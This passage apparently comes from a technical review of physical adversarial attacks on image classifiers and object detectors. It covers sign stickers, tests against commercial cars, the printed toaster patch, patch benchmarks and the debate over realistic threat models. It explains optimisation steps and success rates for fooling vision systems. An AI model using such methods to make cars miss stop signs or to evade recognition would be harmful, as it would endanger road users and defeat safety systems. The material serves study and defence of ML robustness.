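The method also worked on household objects. Inception-v3 labelled a microwave with a single sticker on it "phone" from 9 of 10 positions. It labelled a coffee mug with a sticker "cash machine", the target, from 10 of 14 positions and gave another wrong label from the other four. Those four were all at least 24 inches (61 cm) away, so the mug's label became harder to control with distance.

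### Signs cropped by hand

A classifier needs a picture that is mostly the sign, which a car's camera doesn't provide. For these tests, the researchers cropped every photograph and video frame to the sign by hand so that the pictures of altered signs would match the clean ones used to compute the stickers.

The researchers later repeated the test of the black and white stickers with random crops that showed most or all of the sign. The share of pictures given the target label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively. Imprecise cropping therefore greatly reduced the attacker's control over which label appeared, though it seldom restored the correct one.

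In October 2017, Lu and colleagues objected that the cropping had made the test too easy. They argued that a program that classifies cropped road signs is useful only as part of a detector, which has to find the sign first. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos that Eykholt's team had published. Both found the stop sign in every picture and detected the altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates for the videos and thought the result was too clear to need a significance test.

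They gave several reasons why a cropped picture is a poor substitute for what a detector processes. The two classifiers take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A sign cropped closely and resized to that format fills the picture whether the camera was 5 or 40 feet away. Cropping therefore removes much of the effect of angle and most of the effect of distance, apart from the loss of detail. This may be why the stickers worked so well from far away.

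Detectors also locate objects much less precisely. The usual test accepts a predicted box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to the left just passes, since the overlap is two thirds of a box and the combined area is four thirds. Stickers on a sign must therefore work at many positions within the box. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, and the version of YOLO described in the paper bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers receive.

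Lu and colleagues were puzzled that a pattern could fool a network over a range of distances and angles, and they preferred the simple explanation that cropping had removed most of this variation. The turtle is evidence against this explanation for angle, because cropping an image doesn't change which side of a solid object the camera sees. Distance varied little in the turtle experiment, so the explanation could still be right for distance.

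The October test showed that these stickers, which Eykholt and colleagues had designed to fool a classifier, didn't transfer to a detector. It didn't rule out that stickers designed for a detector could fool one. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a pattern that fooled detectors, and said that finding one, or proving that none exists, was an important problem.

### Stickers made for detectors

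Two months later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) replied with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which presented two rectangular stickers computed for YOLO v2. In their video of a real stop sign with these stickers, the detector found the sign only when the camera was close. They thought a car that detects a stop sign from a few feet away would probably be too late to brake safely. The note contains no success rates. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported these in 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, which describes the method in full.

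They had to change the loss first. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in total. Every box comes with a probability for each of 80 classes. If the attack suppresses the stop sign in one box, another box may still contain it. The new loss is therefore the highest probability of a stop sign in any box *b*:

$$J(x) = \max_{b}\ P_b(\text{stop sign} \mid x).$$

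Suppose three boxes contain a stop sign with probabilities of 0.62, 0.40 and 0.08. The attack first lowers the highest probability, 0.62. Once that value drops below 0.40, the attack starts lowering the second box's probability. This continues until every box is below the detection threshold, which is 0.25 by default in YOLO v2.

In early trials, the stickers failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, where different cells detect it. The team therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. They simulated these changes because fitting stickers to real photographs in so many positions was too complicated. This was a partial return to the purely simulated views they had criticised in the work on the turtle.

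The team also replaced the norm in the size term with total variation, because the norm had produced pixelated stickers that worked less well from further away. Total variation measures abrupt colour changes, and Sharif and colleagues had used it for their glasses. It gave smoother patterns and a longer range.

They filmed each sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the picture. They tried the two stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign. They computed both attacks for YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attacks transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

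| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The results for YOLO v2 answer the objection of October 2017, at least for a detector whose weights the attacker knows. Transfer was much weaker outdoors, where the stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 47 of 249 frames. Even these rates may overstate the stickers' effect, because the researchers give no figures for a clean sign, and some misses could have happened without stickers. Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only when its confidence was at least 80%, a high threshold that makes misses more likely.

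The stickers did especially badly when the camera came so close that part of the sign, including one of the stickers, was out of the picture. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also defeated the attack, because the camera could make out only the sign's shape, colour and lettering. The researchers suggested that an attack under such conditions would have to change the sign's shape, for example by adding attachments to its edge.

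They also made a sticker meant to make YOLO v2 detect a stop sign where there is none. When they put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They describe these results as preliminary.

Outdoors, YOLO v2 still found the sign with the two stickers in 84 of 230 frames. Eykholt and colleagues thought that a real car would generally act on the result from the majority of frames, so the attack would succeed. They called it an open question whether their attack could defeat a car's complete system.

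### Four cars on a parking roof

A few groups have tested physical attacks on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first success against a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs and no access to the system's weights. In the broadest test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four they used.

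Wang and colleagues tried to make the cars miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They chose three attacks that had worked in earlier physical tests on detectors other than the ones they were computed on: the 2018 version of RP2, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Their version of RP2 hid a sign in 60.5% of cases, close to the original's 63.5%. Because the weights of the cars' detectors are secret, they computed the stickers on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on transfer to the cars.

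The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove towards each sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination of car, sign, attack and public detector. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. The timing differs because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards.

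Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations. The last column of the table shows whether the car kept a sign in memory after the sign disappeared.

| Car | Sign | Successful combinations | Remembered the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
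| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from car C2, one with RP2 stickers computed on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB stickers computed on YOLO v5. Both worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in the original study, but it fooled none of these four.

Three runs give little evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, because all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed.

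Wang and colleagues compare the 6.67% with an average of 51.6% in the original papers on the three attacks, but the two figures measure different things. The 6.67% is the share of combinations that succeeded over a whole approach. The 51.6% average includes RP2's 18.9%, which is the share of video frames in which the stickers hid a sign from Faster R-CNN outdoors. For stop signs alone, which Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for, the share of successful combinations would be 2 of 12, or 16.7%.

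The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Their evidence doesn't support "at least", because they added up the sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested cars from only four, and treated one model as representative of each brand.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that hide a sign from a detector so rarely hid it from a car. They parked each car, put a sign in view for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Cars C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three displayed the speed limit after passing it. C1 never retained the sign in memory.

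Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars store a sign's type and location until they have driven past it. The researchers call this design spatial memorization. Because one second of detection is enough to store a sign, an attacker can make the car register a nonexistent sign by fooling it briefly, but hiding a real sign requires fooling it throughout the approach.

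The success rates in earlier papers are averages over many frames and don't account for this kind of memory. If an attack never hides the sign in the far half of the approach and always hides it in the near half, its average success rate is 50%, but a car with this memory always displays the sign.

To estimate the effect without buying cars, Wang and colleagues divide the distance *d* from which a detector can see the sign into *n* equal stretches. In stretch *i*, the attack hides the sign in a share *f*<sub>i</sub> of the frames. If the car drives at speed *v* and needs the time *t* to store a sign, the chance of hiding it for the whole approach is

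$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} .$$

The exponent is the number of chances to store the sign in each stretch. They tested the three attacks outdoors on the detectors each was designed for, with the weights known. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign, by distance in metres.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
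| 10–15 | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach (formula) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

At 25 miles per hour, a car covers 5 metres in about 0.45 seconds. If the car needs that long to store a sign, the exponent is 1, and RP2's chance is 0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1, or about 0.65%. The 6.6% in the last row is an average over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

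The product treats the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't. The same stickers in the same light are likely to work well or badly at several distances, so the true chance may be higher. The formula also counts a detection in the last few metres as a failure of the attack. RP2 performed worst within 15 metres of the sign, and by the same calculation it would hide the sign until that point in 65% of approaches. A car at 25 miles per hour covers those 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, which may be too late to stop, as Eykholt and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

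Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on six detectors that hadn't been used to make the stickers, and the attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average. The formula gives 12.6% for whole approaches, which is much closer to the 6.67% measured on real cars. The researchers conclude that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate.

Memory can't be the only explanation. C1 had no such memory, and all six attacks on it failed, while C2 had it, and two attacks on its stop sign recognition worked every time. Memory also can't explain why C2 was vulnerable for stop signs but not for speed limits. The researchers suspect that the manufacturer tuned the system differently for different signs, but they couldn't look inside it. They rule out maps because no map would contain signs they had put up on a roof for an afternoon.

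The low speed probably also helped the cars. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, and 4.5 seconds at 25. The lower speed makes the exponent in the formula five times as large, because the car has five times as many chances to store the sign and the attack has to defeat every one. Tests at normal speed might have produced more successful attacks, though the researchers had good safety reasons not to run them.

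The same calculation gives far higher success rates for fake signs than for hiding real ones. SIB includes a poster that makes detectors report a stop sign. Its estimated success rate is 87.6% when the attacker knows the detector's weights, compared with 45.1% for hiding a real sign. On unfamiliar detectors, the rates are 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues didn't test the four cars with this poster or with the 2017 attack, which makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The effect of that attack would depend on whether a car replaces its stored detection with a later one.

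### Stickers along the edge of a sign

Stickers can stay on a sign for weeks, but anyone who notices them can remove them. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, describes a less conspicuous design, a narrow ring along the edge of the sign that leaves the number or symbol uncovered. The researchers computed the rings for one road sign classifier and photographed A4 prints of the altered signs with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at three angles up to 15 degrees to either side.

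The rings were less effective on three other classifiers that the researchers hadn't adapted them to. These mislabelled 43.3% to 51.7% of the photographs, compared with 78.3% for the classifier whose weights the researchers had used. All four recognised every clean print, so the rings caused the errors, not the printing or the camera. Any wrong label counted as a success. The researchers cropped the photographs before classifying them, as Eykholt and colleagues had done eight years earlier, so the objection that Lu and colleagues raised in 2017 applies here too.

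## The printed toaster patch, 2017

By the autumn of 2017, several groups had fooled classifiers through a camera, but the attacker had to print a complete picture, make an object or attach something to an existing object. At the end of that year, Brown and colleagues at Google presented a printed sticker that only has to be in the camera's view. In their demonstration, the sticker lies on a table near a banana, and the classifier labels the scene "toaster". They call the patch universal because it works in any scene, robust because it works in different positions and sizes, and targeted because the attacker chooses the label.

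### Three reasons for a visible patch

The first reason Brown and colleagues give is that a patch requires no advance knowledge of the scene. Sharif and colleagues had computed each pair of glasses for one wearer, and the turtle was a single object with its own texture. Universal noise works on unfamiliar pictures, but it has to cover every pixel. An attacker can compute a patch and use it months later in a place they have never seen. They can also post the file online for people who know nothing about neural networks to print. The paper ends with a printable patch for readers to try.

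The second reason is that attackers may not need to hide the attack. Many classifiers work without a person checking each picture, so the sticker may go unnoticed. People who do notice it may not understand its purpose and could take it for art.

The third reason is that most research on defences dealt with small changes to an image, and an attacker who knows that a model resists these can make larger ones. Brown and colleagues didn't test their patch on a defended network, and wrote only that the existing defences "may not be robust" to it.

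A later experiment by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, supports this suspicion for simple pictures. They attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and which nobody had yet broken within that limit. Their attack could change the background by any amount but didn't touch the digit or a two-pixel margin around it. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A cruder attack, which didn't use the network's weights, drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle and typically found an error within six queries.

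### One training step

To compute a patch *p*, the attacker needs a formula for putting it into a picture. Brown and colleagues write *A(p, x, l, t)* for the photograph *x* with the patch at location *l*, after a transformation *t* that resizes and rotates it. In the notation of the first section, this is

$$A(p,x,l,t) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p_{l,t},$$

where *p*<sub>l,t</sub> is the transformed patch at its location, and the mask *m* is one at the pixels that the patch covers. The attacker looks for the patch that gives the target label *ŷ* the highest average log-probability:

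$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

This is Expectation over Transformation with one important addition, because the average also covers many different photographs. One training step could go as follows, with made-up numbers:

1. Draw a photograph at random, such as a dog on a lawn.
2. Draw a place, a size and a rotation. Suppose the patch goes in the lower left corner, covers 10% of a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes it about 95 pixels wide, and leans 12 degrees to the right.
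3. Shrink and turn the patch, then paste it over the photograph.
4. Run the network. If it gives "toaster" a probability of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91.
5. Use backpropagation to find how sensitive the loss is to each pasted pixel, and pass these sensitivities back through the rotation and resizing to the patch file. If the file is twice as wide as the pasted copy, each pasted pixel is roughly the average of four pixels in the file, and each of the four receives a quarter of its sensitivity.
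6. Change the patch slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and start again with a new photograph.

Each training step changes only the patch, not the photograph, and the patch's pixels can take any possible colour, however far from their starting values. A change that makes the classifier more likely to output "toaster" in a scene with a dog may make it less likely to do so in one with a bookshelf. Over many steps, such effects tend to cancel out, while changes that help in most scenes accumulate.

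The logarithm makes the attacker concentrate on scenes where the patch still fails. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 0.02 to 0.03 reduces the loss by 0.41, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 reduces it by only 0.01.

If the attacker wants to disguise the patch, epsilon returns in a new role. Brown and colleagues add the condition

$$\|p-p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

which keeps the patch close to a harmless picture *p*<sub>orig</sub>. The limit now applies to the difference between the patch and that picture, so it doesn't make the sticker faint. Their experiment used a slightly different method. It gave the patch the outline of a peace sign and minimised its L2 distance to a tie-dye pattern.

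### Five networks and a picture of a toaster

The team attacked five CNNs trained on ImageNet: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They compared four ways of getting the label "toaster":

- a patch computed on one network and tested on the same network,
- a patch computed on all five networks together and tested on all five,
- a patch computed on four networks and tested on the fifth, whose weights the attacker didn't use,
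- an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control.

The team pasted patches of each size at random places on 400 test photographs and counted how often the network classified the photograph as a toaster. With 400 photographs, a measured rate of 50% is accurate to about five percentage points either way. The team published the success rates as curves, without a table. All three kinds of patch produced the "toaster" label far more often than the picture of a toaster at the same size, so the networks were responding to more than an object that people would recognise as a toaster.

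The control also accounts for patches that land on the main object. The toaster picture hides as much as the patch does, and there is no particular reason why hiding a dog would make a network output "toaster".

Brown and colleagues note that a patch has to be much larger than the change in the one-pixel attack, because it must produce a chosen label on any photograph, from any position in the image, and on a network the attacker may not know. Their test with the fifth network may make unknown networks look easier to attack than they are. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are versions of the same design, and the paper doesn't say which network the team left out. If it was one of these two, the team had used the other, a very similar network, to compute the patch.

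The disguised patches kept much of their ability to fool the classifier. The team reports this only for patches pasted into image files, and didn't ask people whether the peace sign looked less suspicious than the plain patch.

### From the image file to the table

For the physical test, the team printed the patch on a standard colour printer. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the team put the printed patch on the table, the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attack changed the label without the attacker touching or covering the banana.

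The two percentages are the network's confidence in single photographs. Brown and colleagues provide a video of the printed patch but don't report how often it works. VGG-16 was one of the five networks they had used to compute the patch, so the demonstration shows that the patch can still work after being printed and photographed when the attacker has the network's weights.

The team also pointed a phone running Demitasse, another developer's image recognition app, at the sticker. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest that the colours may be the reason, because they hadn't used a printability term like the one Sharif and colleagues had used for their glasses. This is possible, but the app ran an unknown model and the patch had also been printed and captured by a camera, so the result doesn't show which of these two changes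 weakened the attack.

A patch covers less of the picture the farther it is from the camera. One that covers 10% of the picture from one metre covers 2.5% from two metres and about 1.1% from three. An attacker who needs the patch to cover much of the picture must either print a large one or place it close to the camera, and neither is easy to do unnoticed.

According to the caption under the printable patch, it should be kept within 20 degrees of upright. This limit probably reflects the rotations used in training, since the patch can't be expected to work at angles that training left out. An attacker can control the rotation of a poster on a wall fairly well, but not that of a sticker on a moving object.

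### Does an attack have to be invisible?

The patch drops the requirement that changes to a picture be small, which had defined adversarial examples since 2013. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this requirement never had a good justification in security. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences, nearly all those they surveyed, assumed an attacker who is given a random picture and may change it only within a small limit. They sorted possible attackers by what each is allowed to submit, and looked for a real system that matched each case.

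| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A picture that people can't tell from a given original | None found |
| Any version of a given picture that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face recognition camera and the guards |
| Anything with the necessary content | Spam or malware |
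| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

An attack often doesn't need to be invisible. In the boxing match example, the pirate wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video, and the viewers are on the pirate's side. They will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use such methods.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that in many of the examples a less noticeable change would still help the attacker, who could deny it more easily or use it for longer. But they point out that an attacker who can't make a change invisible will make a visible one instead of giving up.

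They also object that the usual limits don't measure visibility. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes many pixel values by much more than a small epsilon allows. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

They next ask whether a sensible attacker would use an adversarial example at all. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work on every model, from every angle and in any light. Someone who wants to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person needs a disguise that also fools the guard, and patterned glasses wouldn't. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better to apply a spray or simulated mud to the number plate than to use a plate that software misreads, because a person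 may review the photograph.

The toaster patch doesn't clearly pass this test either, because Brown and colleagues don't name a system that anyone would gain from attacking with it. If the aim is only to stop a camera from recognising a banana, covering the banana with a cloth is easier. The patch has an advantage when the attacker can't reach the object, or wants a particular wrong label and has no real object of that kind to put in the scene. The control experiment is useful because it compares the patch with the obvious low-tech alternative, a picture of a toaster.

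Gilmer and colleagues extend the argument with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the network misclassifies one. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary pictures make this easier. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples misclassifies unaltered pictures more than twice as often as the same kind of network after ordinary training.

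Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, disagreed in a separate passage of the paper. He thought counting errors on ordinary pictures misses what matters in security, such as whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces a predictable error for almost any picture, while the test set attack depends on luck. The right balance between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack depends on how often attacks occur. In an example reproduced in the paper, one defended network was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of the inputs came from an attacker using the assumed method.

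### Advertisements as a counterexample

Four months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answered in *AdVersarial* with a case they considered a perfect fit for invisible changes. Some ad blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance. One project, Sentinel, uses a neural network to find them in screenshots of web pages. A website or advertising network that wants to evade the blocker has a specific advertisement to show, so it can't try other pictures until one goes undetected. It also doesn't want to spoil the page for its visitors. The ad blocker runs on the visitor's computer, so the attacker can download it and read the weights, and the whole attack is digital.

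Tramèr and colleagues misled seven visual ad detectors, with success rates of 100%, by altering advertisements, the small logos that label them, and ordinary content. As with the patch, the attacker controls only part of the screenshot and doesn't know what the rest of the page will contain. They used methods from physical attacks and universal noise to produce a single perturbation that worked on nearly all combinations of websites and advertisements. They also showed how one Facebook user could upload an altered picture that makes the ad blocker hide another user's post.

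This is a real example of attackers who have money at stake and benefit from changes that nobody sees, though it is less clear that they need the changes to be invisible. Advertisements are meant to be conspicuous, so a patterned border around one might annoy visitors very little. The need is clearer for the logos, because regulators require advertisements to be clearly recognisable, and a website that visibly defaced the logo could break the rules. The altered ballots described earlier are arguably another example, since voters and election officials handle every sheet and would probably report bubbles with odd patterns.

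Another reply accepts the criticism but keeps small changes as a test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the usual limit on pixel changes "highly limited" as a description of real threats. The limit is precise, however, so researchers can check each other's claims. The paper argues that a model that resists small changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but one that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Goodfellow also co-authored this paper. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, likewise describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

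Researchers still use the test despite the argument about its realism. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes limits of this kind as among the most common in the field and reports that progress on the RobustBench ranking has levelled off in recent years.

An attacker benefits from hiding a change when people look closely at the altered picture and have a reason to object. If nobody watches the camera, the change can be visible. A defender who tests a model only against faint noise may face either kind of attack.

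### Ten patches on 127 networks

Testing a model against patches used to require computing new ones, which is slow, so in *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten finished patches, each with its own target label, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar". They used the method of Brown and colleagues with three CNNs (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). They trained each patch on only 20 photographs, going through them 5,000 times. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of a 224-by-224 picture, and its size stayed fixed during training. They allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way to match the original experiment.

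They pasted each patch into the same 5,000 photographs, at random positions and angles, and ran the resulting 50,000 pictures through 127 networks. The table summarises 15 of these networks in groups of three. The last column counts only predictions that match the patch's target label.

| Networks | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three used to compute the patches | 56.2% to 69.7% | 9.4% to 28.9% | 25.6% to 61.0% |
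| Ordinary training | 69.6% to 73.7% | 41.2% to 54.1% | 1.7% to 10.6% |
| Training on altered or distorted pictures | 56.6% to 76.9% | 19.1% to 63.2% | 2.0% to 9.3% |
| Training on far more pictures | 73.5% to 83.8% | 50.7% to 77.4% | 0.8% to 10.4% |
| Adversarial training | 53.5% to 64.1% | 38.5% to 49.5% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The patches seldom forced the chosen label on networks that had not been used to compute them. The highest success rate on such a network was 10.6%, on Inception-v3, compared with 61.0% on SqueezeNet, which had been used. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern for faint noise in 2016, when targeted attacks transferred much worse than untargeted ones. The target was among Inception-v3's five most likely labels in 31.7% of the pictures, so near misses were more common than successes.

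The patch lowers accuracy partly by covering the object. Its centre was always within 68 pixels of the middle of the picture, both horizontally and vertically, so the patch mostly lay where the main object tends to be. Pintor and colleagues repeated the test with random patterns of the same size, and accuracy fell in close proportion to each network's accuracy on clean pictures. The relation was looser with the computed patches, so their pattern affected some networks more than others.

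The last row of the table is relevant to Brown and colleagues' third reason. It covers three networks that were trained to resist faint noise. The patches lowered their accuracy by 13 to 15.5 percentage points, compared with about 20 to 28 points for networks with ordinary training, and almost never made them give the target label. Training against small changes seems to help somewhat against patches, though Pintor and colleagues stress that these networks resist patches less well than the noise they were trained on. The highest accuracy under attack, 77.4%, came from a network that had simply been trained on far more pictures.

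These numbers are weak evidence of how well a defended network would resist an attacker who targets it directly. Pintor and colleagues computed all their patches on three undefended CNNs, and they describe the benchmark as a quick first check that is less accurate than a real attack on the model being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests in which the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence to be of very limited use. A patch computed with the weights of an adversarially trained network could do considerably better than 0.5%.

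The patches in this benchmark were also smaller than many that an attacker might print, and the three CNNs used to make them are old and fairly simple. Brown and colleagues used larger patches and five networks, most of them deeper. The low transfer rates therefore suggest that small patches made from a few weak models transfer poorly, but they aren't an upper limit on how well adversarial patches can transfer.

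### Distance and angle

None of the 50,000 pictures had passed through a camera. In 2026, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and fixed them to seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder). They photographed the objects from many positions, taking about 305 pictures per scene on average. By default a patch covered 20% of its object, and the attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

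Over all the photographs, the patches succeeded 45.26% of the time, but the rate varied greatly with the position of the camera.

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

Even from nearly straight ahead, the patches worked less than half as often beyond three metres as they did closer up. They almost never worked at a steep angle from less than a metre away. The 66.89% success rate at a steep angle and a medium distance doesn't fit this pattern. The groups may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, in which case a few easy scenes could have raised the figure.

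The conditions were more favourable to the attacker than those in Brown and colleagues' work. Yuan and Zhang made each patch for a single known scene, starting from one photograph of it, and used the weights of the classifier they tested. That classifier was a transformer, and they tested CNNs only in scenes rebuilt by computer. In those scenes, the success of untargeted patches against ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt also depended on the view.

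In the computer tests, stronger random transformations during the optimisation helped up to a point, but further variety brought no consistent gain. Larger patches succeeded more often, though patches of every size failed at some distances and angles. Round and square patches did about equally well.

A penalty on unprintable colours made little difference in these tests. The rebuilt scenes leave out printing errors, so this result doesn't refute Brown and colleagues' guess about why the phone app resisted their sticker.

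In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) examined one reason patches work less well from farther away: neighbouring colours blend when the patch fills fewer pixels. They therefore divided the patch into single-coloured clusters of neighbouring pixels and optimised the clusters' shapes along with their colours. They tested the patch against a detector that finds people.

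They first measured the effect in image files, using average precision, with each detector's own results on unaltered pictures set to 100. Lower values mean the patch hides people better. A patch of random noise shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the person.

| Detector | Random noise | Earlier patch | Clustered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (weights used) | 92.23 | 24.97 | 16.28 |
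| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 33.91 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 44.20 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 66.48 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 69.14 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 77.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 71.11 |
| DETR (a transformer) | 77.68 | 51.22 | 50.61 |

The clusters helped most on the detector whose weights the team had used. On the other detectors, the results ranged from 7.7 points better than the earlier patch (YOLOv5m) to 11 points worse (YOLOv5s). On YOLOv5x, the largest detector in its series, even the better patch did only about 11 points more damage than random noise.

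Bagley and colleagues tested patches in front of a camera by showing them on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities. They filmed the figures from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The screen made the comparison fairer because they could swap patches without moving anything else. It also kept printing errors out of the results. The clustered patches hid the figures better than the earlier patch at most distances and angles, and all the patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved away. But the results were erratic and jumped suddenly from one distance to the next. The team suspects this is partly due to the lighting and the camera's processing. In trials with real people, both kinds of patch suppressed detection only some of the time as the wearers turned and moved.

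They also tested the patches in front of the camera on detectors whose weights they hadn't used, but said the results "were not good enough to be reported".

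## A small patch away from the main object, 2018

The toaster patch had to be fairly large, and it could land on the main object. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) estimate in *LaVAN* that it needed to cover about 10% of the picture to work in about 90% of cases, even when the attacker knew the network's weights. They tried a patch that covered only 2% of the picture and put it in a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the object.

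They attacked Inception-v3 with full access to its weights and edited the image files directly. They did not attempt a physical attack, because they were mainly interested in the blind spots of image classifiers.

### One photograph and one place

The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, as in the mask formula from the first section. With *x′* for the photograph with the pattern *δ* in place, *t* for the target label and *s* for the label the attacker wants to get rid of, the attacker solves

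$$\max_{\delta}\ \big[M_t(x') - M_s(x')\big] .$$

*M* stands for the network's scores before softmax. Optimizing the loss raises the target class's score and lowers that of a second class. In the formula, the second class is the photograph's original label, but Karmon and colleagues also describe it as the class with the highest score. The difference matters if a third class comes to have the highest score. Suppose the original label, "dog", scores 9, "wolf" 8 and the target 3. Lowering only the score for "dog" would soon leave "wolf" with the highest score.

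They used the scores because this made the optimisation faster. If the original label scores 12 and the target 2, raising the target's score to 3 improves this loss by one unit, but it raises the target's probability only from about 0.00005 to 0.00012.

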